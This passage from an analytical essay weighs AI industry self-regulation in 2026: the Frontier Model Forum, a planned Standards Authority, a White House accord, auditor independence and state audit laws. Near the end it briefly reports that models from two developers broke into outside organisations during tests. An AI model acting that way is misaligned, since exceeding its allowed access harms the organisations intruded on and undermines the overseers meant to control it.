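| Disputes can go to a cheap, quick local forum | No |
| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Partly. The White House encourages standards, but competition law limits joint restraint |
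| Large systems have several layers, each with its own rules | Partly. Companies and some states have rules, but the United States and China share none |

AI developers do not fully meet any of the eight conditions. They could fix several of these gaps themselves, for example by agreeing on a scale of penalties and a panel to settle disputes.

Ostrom deliberately left out situations like that of AI developers, who could do major harm to outsiders. In the cases she chose, users of a shared resource could seriously harm only each other. A Törbel family that overgrazed the pasture hurt its neighbours, who all had a vote. Her villages could also survive a few breaches of the rules and learn from them, which may not be possible with an AI catastrophe. Her work therefore supports the claim that a small group can restrain itself for its own sake, but it gives much less reason to expect the group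 to protect everyone else.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research, publishes technical guidance and helps its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It does not inspect or punish its members. In this respect it resembles Responsible Care in its early years, except that the Forum has never claimed to enforce anything.

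Three of the founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now want something stronger. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for top technical staff and large amounts of computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before Amodei published his September essay.

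Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Later reports conflict on whether it has opened. OpenAI has confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, but most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

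Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for the Authority: supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, defining what developers' voluntary promises require in practice, and setting qualifications for independent auditors. Defining the promises could be the most useful task. If the Authority had defined what counts as a "highly capable" model, for instance, Anthropic could not adjust that threshold alone.

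The Authority's founders have not agreed on whether it should also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Some want the Authority to add its own tests. How the two would divide the work is undecided, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the plan.

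The Authority's scope is also in dispute. 李 explains that the Authority would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. The planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of freely downloadable models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the criteria will become a barrier to entry, and that companies will eventually have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Leaving Meta out at first weakens that objection, because a company outside the system bears none of its burdens, but it also leaves a strong competitor free to ignore the standards.

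The people under consideration would bring both experience and conflicts of interest:

| Role | Names reportedly considered |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who led Biden's science office |
| Chair | Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; David Friedberg, an investor |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes, who runs METR; Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation |

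Barnes would be advising a body that sets the qualifications for evaluators while running an evaluator. Christiano has ties to a company the Authority would oversee and to the government centre whose work the Authority might duplicate. Few people understand these systems well, so some overlap in roles is hard to avoid, but the Authority would need strict rules about who takes part in which decision. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, whereas 李 reports that the companies had not yet formally contacted some people on the list.

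The companies say they are copying FINRA, but their plan lacks the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has specified the Authority's enforcement powers. No law would require a developer to join, and a developer could leave without losing the right to sell its models.

The three companies first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have set up a partnership between government and industry, but it failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to find a consensus in the industry before the government got involved. That lets any large company that prefers no standards delay public ones simply by continuing to disagree.

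### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the model to get into other systems.
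2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

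The newsletter AI Central objects that the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the 308-word accord called for less than several of them had publicly demanded that month. It adds that the accord named no auditors and set no penalties or deadlines. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though he too thinks it leaves questions open.

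The complaint about deadlines is now partly out of date. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
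| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor. The board review is only an aim, and the White House announced no consequence for missing any date. The companies had just four weeks to hire an auditor, which favours whichever firm they already use.

Unlike the Authority, the accord includes Meta and xAI, possibly because it commits them to very little cooperation. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, and the accord opens with nearly the same principle. It contains no commitment to slow down, so a company can comply with every layer and still race its competitors.

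The accord also omits the practice Rees found most effective in the nuclear industry, where the Institute shows every chief executive how every plant performed. Under the accord, an AI company's auditor would report only to that company's board, so rivals would not see the results. In an assurance game, a firm holds only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and an audit it cannot see does not raise that confidence. The companies could fix this by showing each other their auditors' conclusions at their regular meetings, provided they did not discuss prices or release plans.

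Because many pledges are available, a developer can choose the ones that restrict it least. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a "Paris call" in which six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, which The National describes as industry-backed guidelines that are not designed to shape future regulation.

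### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor is useful only if it is free to report bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for smoke particles, but 59% actually did.

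The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the state regulator to see accurate reports. The pollution limits were already law, so the experiment shows how to get honest audits when a regulator can act on them.

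Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as was normal practice in Gujarat. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls this area a "giant loophole" in its headline and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results support her concern. Even if it never tested a model, the Standards Authority could assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work. It would not need legal power to do this for developers that agree to take part.

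### Laws that could give auditors force

American law does not yet require most of this. California's law on safety frameworks also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. It does not require regular outside audits, but a developer that promises audits in its framework must carry them out until it publishes a change. A company could therefore give its commitments under the White House accord some legal force by copying them into its California framework.

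Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and other proposals would give outside auditors legal backing nationwide. Tam reports that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but that none has become law.

Existing federal law provides a weaker threat. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a developer that falsely claims to follow a standard. The penalty is for the false claim, so a developer can avoid it by promising less.

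The government also has people who know how supervised self-regulation works. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. But a task force that reports to the president can lose interest or change direction quickly. Duball expects the United States to stick to self-regulation for now (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

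### Scores, and what would change them by 2028

The table scores each body from 0 (absent) to 2 (solid) on four features that mattered in the older industries. The scores are rough judgements, and the Authority's scores apply to its published plans.

| Body | Membership | Inspection | Penalties | Public backing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
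| Responsible Care in the 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Planned Standards Authority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| White House accord | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The accord gets a point for public backing because the White House has set dates and met the companies to discuss them. It gets only one point for membership because Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are missing. None of the AI bodies can penalize a member beyond embarrassing it. The nuclear institute's penalties were modest too, but a utility that ignored them still had to answer to the Commission.

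A body that scores low now could still succeed, since the nuclear institute also began with little more than an office and the backing of a frightened industry. Several results by the end of 2028 would show whether the AI bodies are developing more like the institute or more like Responsible Care.

The Forum mainly shares information, so it succeeds if a warning from one member leads the others to fix the same weakness before it causes harm. Its record in 2026 is not encouraging. By the end of July, models from two of its founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken into outside organisations during tests. It would count against the Forum if two members again had similar accidents, with time between them for a warning.

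The Authority's clearest success would be an unfavourable finding about one of its founders that led the company to delay a release by several months while a close competitor went ahead with its own. The Authority would also need to bring in Meta and xAI. A long run of passes should arouse suspicion. If honest testers would find a serious problem in one model in five, the chance of 20 passes in a row is about 1%. At one model in ten, the chance is 12%. However, developers may fix problems before they submit a model, so a run of passes would be more believable if serious incidents after release also became rarer.

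The first evidence of whether the accord works will come when its deadlines pass. It would be working if all six companies had named auditors on time and, by 2028, at least one had published a damaging audit and kept the auditor. It would be failing if companies replaced auditors who criticised them, or if a serious incident revealed a weakness that an auditor had passed.

There are too few AI developers to repeat the comparison that King and Lenox made across thousands of plants, but Illinois may provide the next best test. Its compulsory audits begin a year after the accord's voluntary ones should be under way, and some of the same companies are likely to face both. If the Illinois auditors find serious failures that the companies' own auditors missed or excused, the voluntary system was too weak. If they find little new, and the companies had already made costly repairs, the case for relying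 on industry-run standards will be much stronger.
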